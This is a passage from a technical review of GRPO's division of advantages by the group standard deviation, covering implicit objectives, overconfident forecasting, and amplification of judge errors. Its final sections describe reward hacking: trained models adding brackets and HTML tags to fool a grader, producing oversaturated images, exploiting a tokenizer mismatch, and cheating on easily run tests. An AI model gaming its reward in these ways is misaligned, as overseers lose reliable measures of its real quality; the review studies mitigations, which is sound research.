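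Suppose a model solves one prompt 50% of the time and another 95% of the time. A parameter change that raises the first rate by three percentage points and lowers the second by two would increase average accuracy. But on the arcsine scale, a point counts more than twice as much at 95% as at 50%, so the change is a net loss. Training without dividing by the standard deviation would move the parameters toward this change, while GRPO with large groups would move them away from it.

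The curve flattens as p rises to one half and steepens after that. Two prompts at 10% therefore count for more than one at 0% and one at 20%, but two prompts at 90% count for less than one at 80% and one at 100%, even though average accuracy is the same within each comparison. So the objective favours spreading success across hard prompts but, oddly, favours finishing one easy prompt at the expense of another.

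Thrampoulidis and colleagues also showed how to start from an objective and find the scaling that optimizes it. To maximize any smooth function F(p), a trainer can multiply the mean-centred advantage by the derivative F′, evaluated at the group's success rate. This is exact only for large groups, but it shows that dividing by the standard deviation is one of many options. Davis and Recht note that dividing by the variance instead leads to an objective close to the log-odds.

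### Ordinary group sizes

The weight 1/√(p(1 − p)) grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, but the bias in groups of practical size is nowhere near that extreme.

Davis and Recht's exact formula for finite groups shows why. It compares the advantage an answer would get by passing with the one it would get by failing, with its siblings' results held fixed. The gap between the two, averaged over the siblings' possible results, is the weight on ∇p. Without division by the standard deviation, the gap is always (G − 1)/G. With the division, the gap depends on the siblings' results and is largest, at √(G − 1), when they all fail or all pass. In a group of eight, this maximum is 2.65, and the gap falls to 1.77 when the seven siblings split three to four. The table gives the resulting weights for different success rates.

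| Success rate | No division, G = 8 | Division, G = 8 | Division, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.875 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.875 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.875 | 2.47 | 4.59 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.875 | 2.61 | 10.05 |

With eight answers per prompt, a point of accuracy at 1% counts 1.4 times as much as a point at 50%, compared with five times in a very large group. In groups of two or three, dividing by σ changes only the step size, because every mixed group of that size has the same σ. The reweighting begins at four answers and grows with group size. A trainer who divides by σ and raises G to reduce noise therefore also changes the objective. The small constant that GRPO code adds to σ to avoid dividing by zero weakens this reweighting. Davis and Recht show that a larger constant brings the objective back toward plain p.

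Bay and Yearick turned the same arithmetic into a rule for choosing G. On average, a group's update is a fraction of the large-group update, roughly

1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p)).

A trainer needs about 1/(8δp(1 − p)) answers to keep the shortfall below δ. An exact calculation shows that reaching 95% of the large-group update takes 11 answers for a prompt with a 50% success rate, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. With the usual eight answers, a prompt at 50% gets 93% of the large-group update and a prompt at 5% gets 54%. The approximation gives 67% for the prompt at 5%, because it overestimates the update when success rates are near 0% or 100%, where many groups are unanimous and contribute nothing.

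They conclude that using a single group size for all prompts gives the easy and hard ones too little weight. This is true if the goal is to optimize the arcsine objective. Otherwise, it isn't clear that those prompts need more weight, since smaller groups just keep the weights closer to those of plain accuracy. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the reason to sample more answers is to reduce noise.

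### How much weight moves

The practical effect depends on how many training prompts have success rates near 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick estimated it with Big-Math, a dataset in which 215,608 mathematics problems come with Llama-3.1-8B's success rate p over 64 attempts. They weighted each problem by its large-group factor, which is p(1 − p) without the division and √(p(1 − p)) with it, and compared each problem's share of the total, which they call gradient mass. Problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time had 13.9% of the mass without the division and 24.7% with it. The share for problems solved 40% to 60% of the time fell from 22.8% to 17.5%.

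The near doubling applies to very large groups. Bay and Yearick also simulated training with eight answers per group, using 6,000 prompts, 150 steps and starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. In that simulation, dividing by the standard deviation raised the extreme prompts' share of the gradient mass much less, from 14.3% to 17.0%.

In the simulation, the quarter of the prompts that started out hardest nevertheless reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. This is weak evidence that dividing helps a model learn hard prompts. Each simulated prompt has its own single parameter, so progress on one never affects another, and the conflicts that separate the two objectives cannot arise. Dividing therefore changes only the speed of learning here, and much of that change has nothing to do with difficulty. Since σ never exceeds one half, dividing by it at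 least doubles the update from every mixed group. At G = 8, it multiplies the average step by 2.1 on an evenly split prompt and by up to 3.0 on the hardest ones. A higher learning rate would provide the factor of 2.1 without any reweighting. Bay and Yearick call a full language-model run the natural next test.

Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, measured how the gradient divides among prompts in real training, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With GRPO on GSM8K, prompts that the model solved at least 90% of the time accounted for 36.4% of the gradient. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the figure was 9.6%. They blame the normalization for the weight on solved prompts, but they did not compare against a run that centred advantages on the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The model also solves about three quarters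 of GSM8K, so many of the prompts are easy for it to begin with. The gap between the two tasks suggests that the mix of prompts matters at least as much as the divisor.

### Error or choice

Liu and colleagues consider the division a mistake, because a trainer who wants the highest average reward should follow the gradient of average reward, which doesn't contain σ. The derivation above supports them, but it doesn't show that average reward on the training prompts is the best thing to maximize. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function of p to p itself, but they also think the choice matters little. They compare it to the choice between log loss and hinge loss, two standard classifier objectives that give similar results with enough data.

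*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to favour hard prompts. It proposes maximizing log p, just as supervised learning maximizes the log-probability of the right label. The weight on ∇p is then 1/p, so a prompt the model solves 1% of the time gets fifty times the weight of one it solves 50% of the time. By this standard, GRPO is right to give hard prompts extra weight but doesn't give them enough, since even in large groups its weight grows only as 1/√p.

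The paper's method, MaxRL, divides the mean-centred advantage by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation. On a maze task with a tiny model, RLOO with 128 answers per prompt did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. When Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on mathematics, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* reports that dividing by the mean also made little difference in its much shorter GSM8K runs.

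Davis and Recht observe that log p can naturally be read as a likelihood only when a question has a single correct answer, which weakens the analogy with supervised learning. MaxRL's derivation avoids this limit by treating the reasoning as a hidden step and only the final result as the label. That suits a mathematics problem with one numerical result better than a programming task, which many different programs can solve.

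The extra weight on nearly solved prompts is much harder to defend. Under log p, a prompt's weight falls steadily as p rises, but under GRPO it rises again once p passes one half. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that this rise contributes to a known side effect of GRPO, in which the trained model may solve fewer problems than the model it started from when both are allowed many attempts per problem. But RLOO, which doesn't divide by σ, showed the same severe decline in that paper's GSM8K runs, so the rise in weight can't be the whole explanation.

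Hernandez and colleagues tested a replacement for GRPO's advantage that bounds the weight on easy prompts in groups of any size. It raised accuracy from 73.5% to 75.8% on GSM8K, from 57.7% to 58.1% on Countdown and from 50.9% to 51.8% on DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems. These gains are modest, but the largest is on GSM8K, where easy prompts had taken up so much of the gradient, and one would expect that if the weight on easy prompts was harming training.

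Trainers can also keep the extra weight on hard prompts and remove it from easy ones. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analysed a version of GRPO that multiplies the advantages by the group's failure rate, 1 − k/G. In large groups, the weight on ∇p becomes √((1 − p)/p), which is 4.4 at a success rate of 5% and 0.23 at 95%. They note that the developers of Kimi 1.5, a reasoning model, had used an equivalent scheme, sampling prompts in proportion to their failure rates.

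The best-known property of GRPO's symmetric weighting is that estimated success rates have roughly constant noise on the corresponding arcsine scale. This is a good reason to estimate success rates on that scale, but little reason to use it to judge how much they are worth. Other defences of the weighting concern the curvature of the objective, which affects how well training runs, more than what training should aim for.

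All of these results depend on pass/fail rewards, for which σ is a function of p alone. With graded rewards, two prompts can have the same mean reward but very different standard deviations. In a large group the expected update is still ∇E[r]/σ, but this is the gradient of a fixed objective only if σ is a function of the mean alone. In general σ depends on the whole distribution of rewards, so GRPO does not follow the gradient of any fixed objective. Hernandez and colleagues prove a similar limitation for their own method in finite groups, using a counterexample with only two answers and three possible rewards.

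## Overconfident forecasts when outcomes are random (August 2025 onward)

Forecasting is a task with graded rewards. A model reasons about a yes/no question on an uncertain event and states a probability, which the trainer scores against what happened. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes models trained this way badly overconfident. The division changes which forecast is optimal when outcomes are random, whereas with pass/fail rewards and a fixed answer key it only changes how much each prompt counts.

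The reward in the experiments is the log-likelihood of the observed outcome, which for a forecast f is ln f if the event happens and ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. If the event's true chance is q, the expected reward is q ln f + (1 − q) ln(1 − f). This is highest at f = q, so a model does best by stating the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Another example is the Brier score, which as a reward is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

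A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, typically ten, and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

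### Why extreme forecasts win

All the answers in a group forecast the same event, so the trainer scores them against the same outcome. Suppose the event's true probability is 0.7 and a group contains two forecasts, 0.70 and 0.99.

| Outcome | Reward of 0.70 | Reward of 0.99 | Advantage of 0.99, mean-centred | Advantage of 0.99, with the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (70% of the time) | −0.36 | −0.01 | +0.17 | +1 |
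| No (30% of the time) | −1.20 | −4.61 | −1.70 | −1 |
| Average | −0.61 | −1.39 | −0.39 | +0.40 |

On average, the forecast of 0.99 gets a much lower reward than the correct one, so mean-centring alone gives it a negative average advantage. It gains a little when the event happens and loses ten times as much when it doesn't. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equal in size. Because the event happens more often than not, the average advantage becomes positive, and training pushes the model away from the correct forecast.

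*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The forecast nearer to the outcome gets +1 and the other gets −1, however far apart they are. The choice of scoring rule no longer matters either, because the Brier score ranks the two forecasts in the same order and so produces the same advantages.

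For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec derived an approximation. With the division, the expected advantage of a forecast f is about

q · (r(f, yes) − μ_yes) / σ_yes + (1 − q) · (r(f, no) − μ_no) / σ_no,

where r(f, yes) is the reward of f if the event happens, and μ_yes and σ_yes are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards that the model's forecasts would then earn. The terms marked "no" are the same quantities for the other outcome. Without the two divisors, the expression is the true advantage, and mean-centring gives (G − 1)/G of it. In any one group, dividing by a positive number cannot reverse the update. But the same question produces one group if the event happens and a differently scaled one if it doesn't, and the division changes the balance between them.

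When the forecasts cluster above one half, σ_no is larger than σ_yes, because ln(1 − f) changes faster there than ln f. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalty for a confident forecast that proves wrong more than the reward for one that proves right. Bereket and Leskovec simulated this with groups of 1,000 forecasts and a true chance of 0.7. When the forecasts were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, the two standard deviations were equal by symmetry and GRPO's advantages were close to the true ones. When the forecasts clustered around 0.7, GRPO overestimated the advantage of higher ones, and the error grew as the forecasts rose, so overconfidence leads to more overconfidence.

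In the approximation, the division in effect multiplies the true odds, q/(1 − q), by σ_no/σ_yes. If the forecasts are bunched closely around f, that ratio is about f/(1 − f). So when the true chance is 0.7 and the model's forecasts have settled near it, training pulls them toward 0.84, and once they reach 0.84, the target is 0.93. For any event with a true chance above one half, the target stays above the forecasts until they reach the highest value allowed.

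The ratio f/(1 − f) arises for any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, not only the logarithmic one. If the true chance of an event is f, then f is the best forecast, so a slight change to it must gain as much on one outcome as it loses on the other, after weighting by their chances. The score therefore changes f/(1 − f) times as fast when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Bereket and Leskovec saw the same pattern in simulated advantages for the Brier score, and conjectured that strictly proper rules in general would lead to overconfidence under GRPO. This argument supports their conjecture for yes/no events with forecasts that are close together.

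### Simulated questions and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec generated 10,000 questions in 20 categories to test the prediction where the true chances are known. They drew a chance between 0 and 1 for each category and drew each question's outcome using that chance. In place of a language model, they used a table of parameters to select one of 99 forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. GRPO drove the forecast to 0.99 in every category with a true chance above one half and to 0.01 in every category with a true chance below it.

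They then trained Qwen3-4B, a real language model, on results from a laboratory screen in which biologists had turned down the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time. Each prompt names one of these genes and lists 15 marker genes that describe a pattern of activity in the cell. The model outputs a probability, from 1% to 99%, that turning down the gene strongly affects the pattern. The researchers balanced the data between strong effects and the rest, and tested the model on genes left out of training.

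| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Accuracy, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

The calibration error of 0.239 matches what would result if every forecast collapsed to nearly 0 or 1. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, events forecast at 0.99 happen about 75% of the time, a gap of 0.24.

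Accuracy hardly differs because it depends only on whether a forecast falls on the correct side of 50%. The division exaggerates the model's confidence in the likelier outcome but leaves the forecast on the same side, so a trainer who monitors only accuracy would miss the problem. The division also makes the model worse at ranking events by likelihood. In the simulation, an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't 82% of the time without the division and 75% with it, because a model that gives only two different forecasts cannot rank events that share the same one.

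Clipping could also have caused the overconfidence, because it biases the update too. In the simulation, Bereket and Leskovec compared one gradient step per batch, where clipping has no effect, with ten steps at clipping thresholds of 0.2 and 0.001. GRPO's calibration error was 0.239 in every setting, and no other method's exceeded 0.008. Length division cannot explain the result in the gene experiment, because they left it out.

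The simulation isolates the effect especially well because each category has its own parameters. Giving some questions more weight than others, as discussed in the previous section, can therefore change only the speed of learning in each category. The gene experiment is less controlled, and its GRPO result comes from late in training. For the other three methods, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best reward on validation data. GRPO's validation reward began to fall early, but they tested it at the same late checkpoint to see where its forecasts would end up. Its error would probably have been smaller at the peak.

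### Questions with many outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes, such as which of several candidates will win an election. Let q_k be the true chance of outcome k given the evidence the model has gathered, and let σ_k be the standard deviation of the scores its forecasts would receive if k happened. Mean-centring still preserves the direction of the expected update, but they prove that with the division, in the limit of very large groups, it becomes the update that a proper score would give if the chance of outcome k were

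(q_k / σ_k) / (sum of q_j / σ_j over all outcomes j).

(This leaves out the small constant added to each σ.) These altered chances match the true ones only if every σ_k is the same.

The proposition allows for distortions other than overconfidence. The altered chances are sharper than the true ones if likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations, but other patterns can flatten them or move probability from one outcome to another. Flattening can occur temporarily even on a yes/no question. If the true chance is 0.7 but the forecasts are bunched around 0.2, the altered chance is 0.37, which is closer to an even split than the true chance is. The altered chance rises as the forecasts rise, and the model still ends up overconfident. With more than two outcomes, the end point is harder to predict because the weights depend on the current forecasts and the formula describes only the next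 update.

AlphaBet is an agent that searches a dated news archive and forecasts questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, on several dates before each event is settled. Ye and colleagues built it on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters. To test the division, they trained the agent with and without it under both a Brier reward and a log reward. The table gives the Brier loss on 3,188 test forecasts after 39 training steps. With many outcomes, the loss ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

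| Training reward | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.673 | 0.763 |
| Log | 0.687 | 0.779 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so the runs with the division finished worse than they started. Under the Brier reward, about half of the gap between runs with and without the division comes from output that the evaluators could not use as a forecast. Each such case counts as a loss of 2, and there were 121 with the division and 3 without it. Under the log reward the counts were 10 and 13, so almost the whole gap reflects worse probabilities.

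Ye and colleagues also compared only the forecasts that were usable in both runs of a pair. The model's top choice was correct about equally often with and without the division. The division mainly worsened the match between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The forecasts were too confident, as in the yes/no experiments.

These paired runs differ only in whether the training code includes the division, so they test its overall effect but can't show that the mechanism in the proposition caused it. The proof holds the evidence fixed, whereas the 16 agents in a group ran their own searches and could read different articles. The proof also excludes the penalties for badly formatted output, which entered the rewards and therefore σ. The division also gave extra weight to questions on which the agents' rewards differed little, which could have affected the result. Each condition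 was a single training run, and the confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for random variation between training runs.

AlphaBet's main results don't test the effect of the division, because the main agent trained without it throughout. That agent's Brier loss fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. A version trained on one date per event, also without the division, reached a Brier loss of 0.668 and an accuracy of 47.2%, so forecasting on several dates accounts for part of the gain.

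### Other scoring rules

Bereket and Leskovec trained only with the log-likelihood, but Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already encountered the same problem with the Brier score. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the probability scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the share was 7.9%. These shares don't measure calibration, since extreme forecasts are sometimes right, but a forecast of exactly 0 is clearly a mistake when an event is merely unlikely.

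When the division was removed in those runs, some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke into fragments. Turtel and colleagues warn that training without the division is more sensitive to outliers, and they added penalties for gibberish and unexplained answers when they moved to a larger training set. However, AlphaBet's Brier runs produced far more unusable output with the division than without it, so it isn't clear that the division generally protects against such failures.

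Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B with five strictly proper scoring rules, using mean-centred advantages and groups of eight. They did not divide by the group's standard deviation because they wanted the size of the learning signal to depend on the scoring rule, not on the mix of forecasts in the group. Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.110 to 0.043 with the log score, 0.054 with the spherical score and 0.057 with the Brier score. The other two rules belong to the beta family, which lets a trainer choose where on the probability scale errors matter most. The one that stresses low probabilities reduced the error to 0.045, while the one that stresses probabilities near one half reduced it only to 0.095.

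Each rule had only one run, so the smaller differences could be chance. No run used the division, so the experiment doesn't show its effect under the spherical or beta scores. All five rules improved calibration, so training on outcomes with a proper score doesn't have to harm it. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) makes the broader claim that such training degrades calibration in practice.

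Other developers of forecasting models have stopped dividing by the standard deviation, though not always to improve calibration. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, did so to make updates more stable when the rewards in a group vary little. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the forecasting developer Mantic also dropped the division, and found the Brier score more stable than the log score, perhaps because the Brier score is bounded. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) cites Bereket and Leskovec for the point that, with a continuous reward, the division can turn small differences between answers into extreme updates.

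## Tiny score differences and reward hacking with learned judges (August 2025 onward)

Trainers can score a forecast against what happened, but a summary, a picture or a piece of medical advice has no such outcome. For these they usually rely on a learned judge, which is either a reward model or a general language model with grading instructions. The judge's score is a proxy for quality, so it is open to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test, calling a score hackable if a model that maximizes it can end up worse, by the true standard, than the model training started from.

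*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example of reward hacking. A small language model, given the correct answer in its prompt, graded solutions to GSM8K's grade-school math problems from 1 to 5. The grades rose sharply during training, but test accuracy peaked early, and the trained model began exploiting the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and HTML tags.

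A judge that rewards brackets is flawed under any training method, but several papers since August 2025 have argued that GRPO makes the problem worse, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small scoring errors.

### Losing the size of the gap

Suppose a trainer replaces every reward r in a group with ar + c, where a is positive. The mean becomes ar̄ + c and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so the GRPO advantage is

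(arᵢ + c − ar̄ − c) / (aσ) = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

the same as before. This is convenient when judges use different scales, since a judge that scores from 0 to 100 trains the model just as one that scores from 0 to 1 would. But the advantages no longer show whether the answers in a group differ greatly or hardly at all. Mean-centring removes c and keeps a.

Take a group of eight in which seven honest answers score 0.60 and one answer exploits a flaw in the judge.

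| Score of the exploit | Mean-centred: exploit | Mean-centred: each honest answer | With the division: exploit | With the division: each honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | +0.009 | −0.001 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1.00 | +0.35 | −0.05 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a judge flaw that adds 0.01 to one answer's score earns as much reinforcement as one that adds 0.40. If the eighth answer had also scored 0.60, every advantage would be zero. Its inflated score instead gives each of the seven honest answers an advantage of −0.38, even though their text and scores are the same in both cases.

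The small constant ε that GRPO code adds to σ multiplies each advantage by σ/(σ + ε), which matters only when σ is about as small as ε. With ε = 0.0001, the exploit that scores 0.61 still gets +2.57, and its advantage falls to half of 2.65 only when the score gap shrinks to 0.0003. A constant of 0.1 would again distinguish small gaps from large ones, giving +0.08 for a score of 0.61 and +1.51 for 1.00. However, it would have to be chosen to fit the judge's scale, because advantages depend on the scale of the scores once ε matters.

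Dividing by the standard deviation limits the damage from extremely high scores. No answer in a group of eight can receive an advantage above 2.65, whereas mean-centring alone would give an exploit that scored 100 an advantage of 87. Unfortunately, the same limit applies to penalties. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that cheat on a test that is easy to run, when the trainer can properly check only some of the passing answers. One remedy is to give each detected cheat an extra-large penalty to compensate for the cheats that the trainer misses. With mean-centring alone, the expected update is then the same as if the trainer had checked every passing answer.

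With the division, the penalty hits the limit, and all other answers in the group, including undetected cheats, get nearly the same positive advantage. In a group of four cheats and four honest failures, the cheats' combined advantage, divided by the group size, averages +0.016 when 28% of passing answers are checked. It would be −0.468 with full checking and +0.468 with none. At the 28% rate, the penalty nearly cancels the push toward cheating but does not reverse it.

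Dividing by σ changes how much a group counts relative to the rest of the batch, but it never reverses the group's update, so it cannot turn an unrewarded exploit into a rewarded one. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as true quality plus error, so σ² is roughly the sum of their variances. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.02 in two groups, while true quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first and 0.005 in the second. Error then accounts for 94% of the score variance in the second group. With mean-centring alone, the second group's advantages are about a tenth as large as the first's, while GRPO makes them equally large.

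That paper tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a learned reward model for open-ended requests. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge, from 57.0% to 61.2%, and on creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. The evaluator was not the reward model used in training, so the gain is unlikely to come only from exploiting that reward model better. With pass/fail rewards on mathematics, the division made little difference, as expected if the harm comes from scoring error.

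### "Illusory advantage" in image generation

The argument first became prominent in training text-to-image models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed in *Pref-GRPO* that judges often give almost equal scores to images made from the same prompt. GRPO turns these small gaps into full-sized advantages, which Wang and colleagues call illusory. When they trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the judge, the score kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated from around step 160. With UnifiedReward as the judge, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style.

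HPSv2's scores varied less within each group and hacking appeared sooner, which Wang and colleagues take as support for their explanation. This is weak evidence, because the two judges differ in many other ways and a small σ is not harmful in itself. Multiplying all of HPSv2's scores by 100 would make σ a hundred times larger without changing any advantage. The relevant quantity is the share of the variation that is error, which σ does not measure.

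To address this, they replace scores with win rates. A judge compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of the other images it beats. GRPO then normalizes these win rates as usual. On UniGenBench, a test of how well images follow their prompts, the model trained this way scored 69.5, compared with 63.6 for the model trained on UnifiedReward scores and 61.3 for the original model. On GenEval, an older test of the same ability, the same three models scored 70.5, 67.3 and 62.9.

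But the winning run also used a different judge, designed for comparing pairs. To separate the two changes, Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates. This considerably reduced the dark drift in their sample images, but raised the UniGenBench score only from 63.6 to 64.3. So about 0.7 of the 5.8 points came from using win rates, and the rest from the new judge. The independent measures of image quality apparently don't detect this kind of hacking, since they rose above the original model's level in every run, including the ones with visible artefacts.

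It is also not obvious why win rates should help. Wang and colleagues say that win rates spread the rewards out, but GRPO's advantages don't depend on spread. Win rates also discard the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, which the division preserves. If a judge ranks eight images without ties, their win rates run in equal steps from 0 to 1, and the best image gets an advantage of +1.53 whether it won clearly or narrowly. An exploit far ahead of the rest of its group therefore gets +1.53 instead of nearly +2.65. This benefit disappears in the group with seven scores of exactly 0.60, because the exploit beats every other answer, the tied answers beat none, and the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38.

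With win rates, an image's reward also depends on the other images in its group, so the unbiasedness proof for the group mean does not cover it, and mean-centring gives win rates slightly more weight than ordinary rewards.

He et al. tried the simpler change of dropping the division. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render legible text, using a text-recognition score as the reward, and scored the images with judges not used in training.

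| Model | Text score (training reward) | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 |
| GRPO | 0.93 | 4.67 | 0.61 | 8.11 |
| Without the division | 0.92 | 4.88 | 0.68 | 8.32 |
| Without the division, with a drift penalty | 0.86 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 9.89 |

This is a cleaner comparison than the one in *Pref-GRPO*, because the second and third rows use the same reward and reach nearly the same training score. Removing the division recovered about half of the decline on the Aesthetic measure, a third on ImageReward and an eighth on HPSv3. The model still scored lower on all three measures than it had before training, so the hacking continued by He and colleagues' definition. A penalty for drifting from the original model eliminated the rest of the decline but somewhat reduced text accuracy.

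*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) puts the amplification of unreliable scores "at the heart of reward hacking" in language models. The image results suggest that amplification plays a smaller role. Most of the damage there came from optimizing a score that measures only the legibility of text, and the division made it worse.

He and colleagues also object that win rates take a lot of compute and work only with judges that compare pairs. But win rates can also be computed from ordinary scores, which answers the second objection. Wang and colleagues did find that using win rates increased judging time per training step from 3 to 7 seconds with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of sixteen.

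### One inflated score and the other answers' baseline

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how an unsupported score affects the honest answers. Suppose a trainer suspects the exploit in the group of eight and cuts its weight to a tenth. If the cut comes after normalization, the exploit's advantage falls from 2.65 to 0.26, but the other seven stay at −0.38 because the suspicious score has already shifted the mean and standard deviation. Using the reduced weight to calculate the mean and standard deviation as well raises the honest answers to −0.12, but it leaves the exploit at +0.84, almost a third of its original advantage.

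Their method, STAR, gives every answer two scores and assigns the answer a lower trust weight when the suspect score exceeds the other by too much. It uses this weight in an outlier-resistant estimate of the group's centre, then to limit the answer's own advantage. In the example, the exploit's advantage could be at most 0.1, and each honest answer's at most about 0.014 in magnitude. STAR also estimates one scale for the whole batch instead of a separate σ for each group, so it does not automatically magnify small score differences within a group.

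Language models represent text as numbered tokens, and different models number them differently. The first experiment passed the trained model's token numbers straight to the reward model, which therefore read different text from what the trained model had written. Under ordinary GRPO, the trained model exploited this fault, raising the faulty score from −1.9 to 9.6 and filling the 2,048-token limit by step 235. Under STAR, the faulty score ended at −0.6, while the score of the properly converted text rose from 3.1 to 4.9.

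The comparison is weak evidence about normalization, because the STAR run optimized the proper score and the GRPO run optimized the faulty one. Tian and colleagues ran a control in which ordinary GRPO, with the division, trained on the proper score. It gained 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 for STAR, and its answers were much shorter. Fixing the judge's input was therefore enough to stop the exploit, but the control does not establish that GRPO is better, because it averaged token losses differently and each method had only one run.

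Medical advice provided a better test. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B on the same score, which GPT-4o-mini assigned by checking each response against a list of criteria. STAR also had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judge responses without the list, and used those judgments only to set the trust weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated the results.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
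| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Criteria credited only by the training judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

STAR improved the independent score while slightly lowering the one it was optimizing, which is consistent with less reward hacking. The same scoring method was used in training, so a change of reward can't explain the gain. But the second judge's information could explain it, as could STAR's other changes, since it also changed the scale, bounded the advantages and skipped groups it rated as too unreliable. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from the effect of protecting the honest answers' baseline.

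### Combining several scores

Many trainers add scores for several qualities and normalize the total. *MO-GRPO* (2025) points out that the score with the most variation then dominates. In its machine-translation runs, GRPO optimized readability but not fidelity to the original. The paper proposes normalizing each score within the group before adding them, so that rescaling any one score has no effect.

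This fixes the imbalance but brings back the problem of tiny gaps, now for each score separately. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and a style judge gives 0.61 to one wrong answer and 0.60 to everything else. If the trainer adds the scores before normalizing, that wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.98. If the trainer normalizes each score separately, the same answer gets −1 for correctness and +2.65 for its 0.01 lead in style, a total of +1.65, while each correct answer gets only +0.62.

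*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing reasoning scores only among correct answers. Its judge, GPT-OSS-20B, scores the quality of a mathematical solution as 0, 0.5 or 1. When this score was the only reward, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, reached 44.0% within 300 steps. Answers then became very long, and accuracy later fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the judge's score approached its maximum. PAPO instead normalizes correctness over the whole group and the reasoning score over the correct answers, then adds the two advantages, so a wrong answer gains nothing from a high reasoning score.

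With Qwen2.5-7B, PAPO reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench, compared with 46.3% for correctness alone. Multiplying the two scores and normalizing once gave 46.7%. Normalizing them separately over the whole group gave 49.6%, so most of the gain came from separating them and the rest from excluding wrong answers. Across five model configurations and six benchmarks, PAPO won 28 of 30 comparisons.

Tan and colleagues partly attribute the weak result for multiplication to groups in which every answer is correct, where they expect similar reasoning scores to produce almost no signal. GRPO's invariance to reward scale contradicts this. In such a group the product is just the reasoning score, and dividing by the standard deviation scales up even small differences, exactly as in PAPO. PAPO's benefit over multiplication must come from mixed groups, where a single σ also includes the gap between right and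 wrong answers. If four of eight answers are correct and the judge scores them 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, multiplication gives the better pair an advantage of 1.51 and the weaker pair 0.30, while PAPO gives them 2 and 0.

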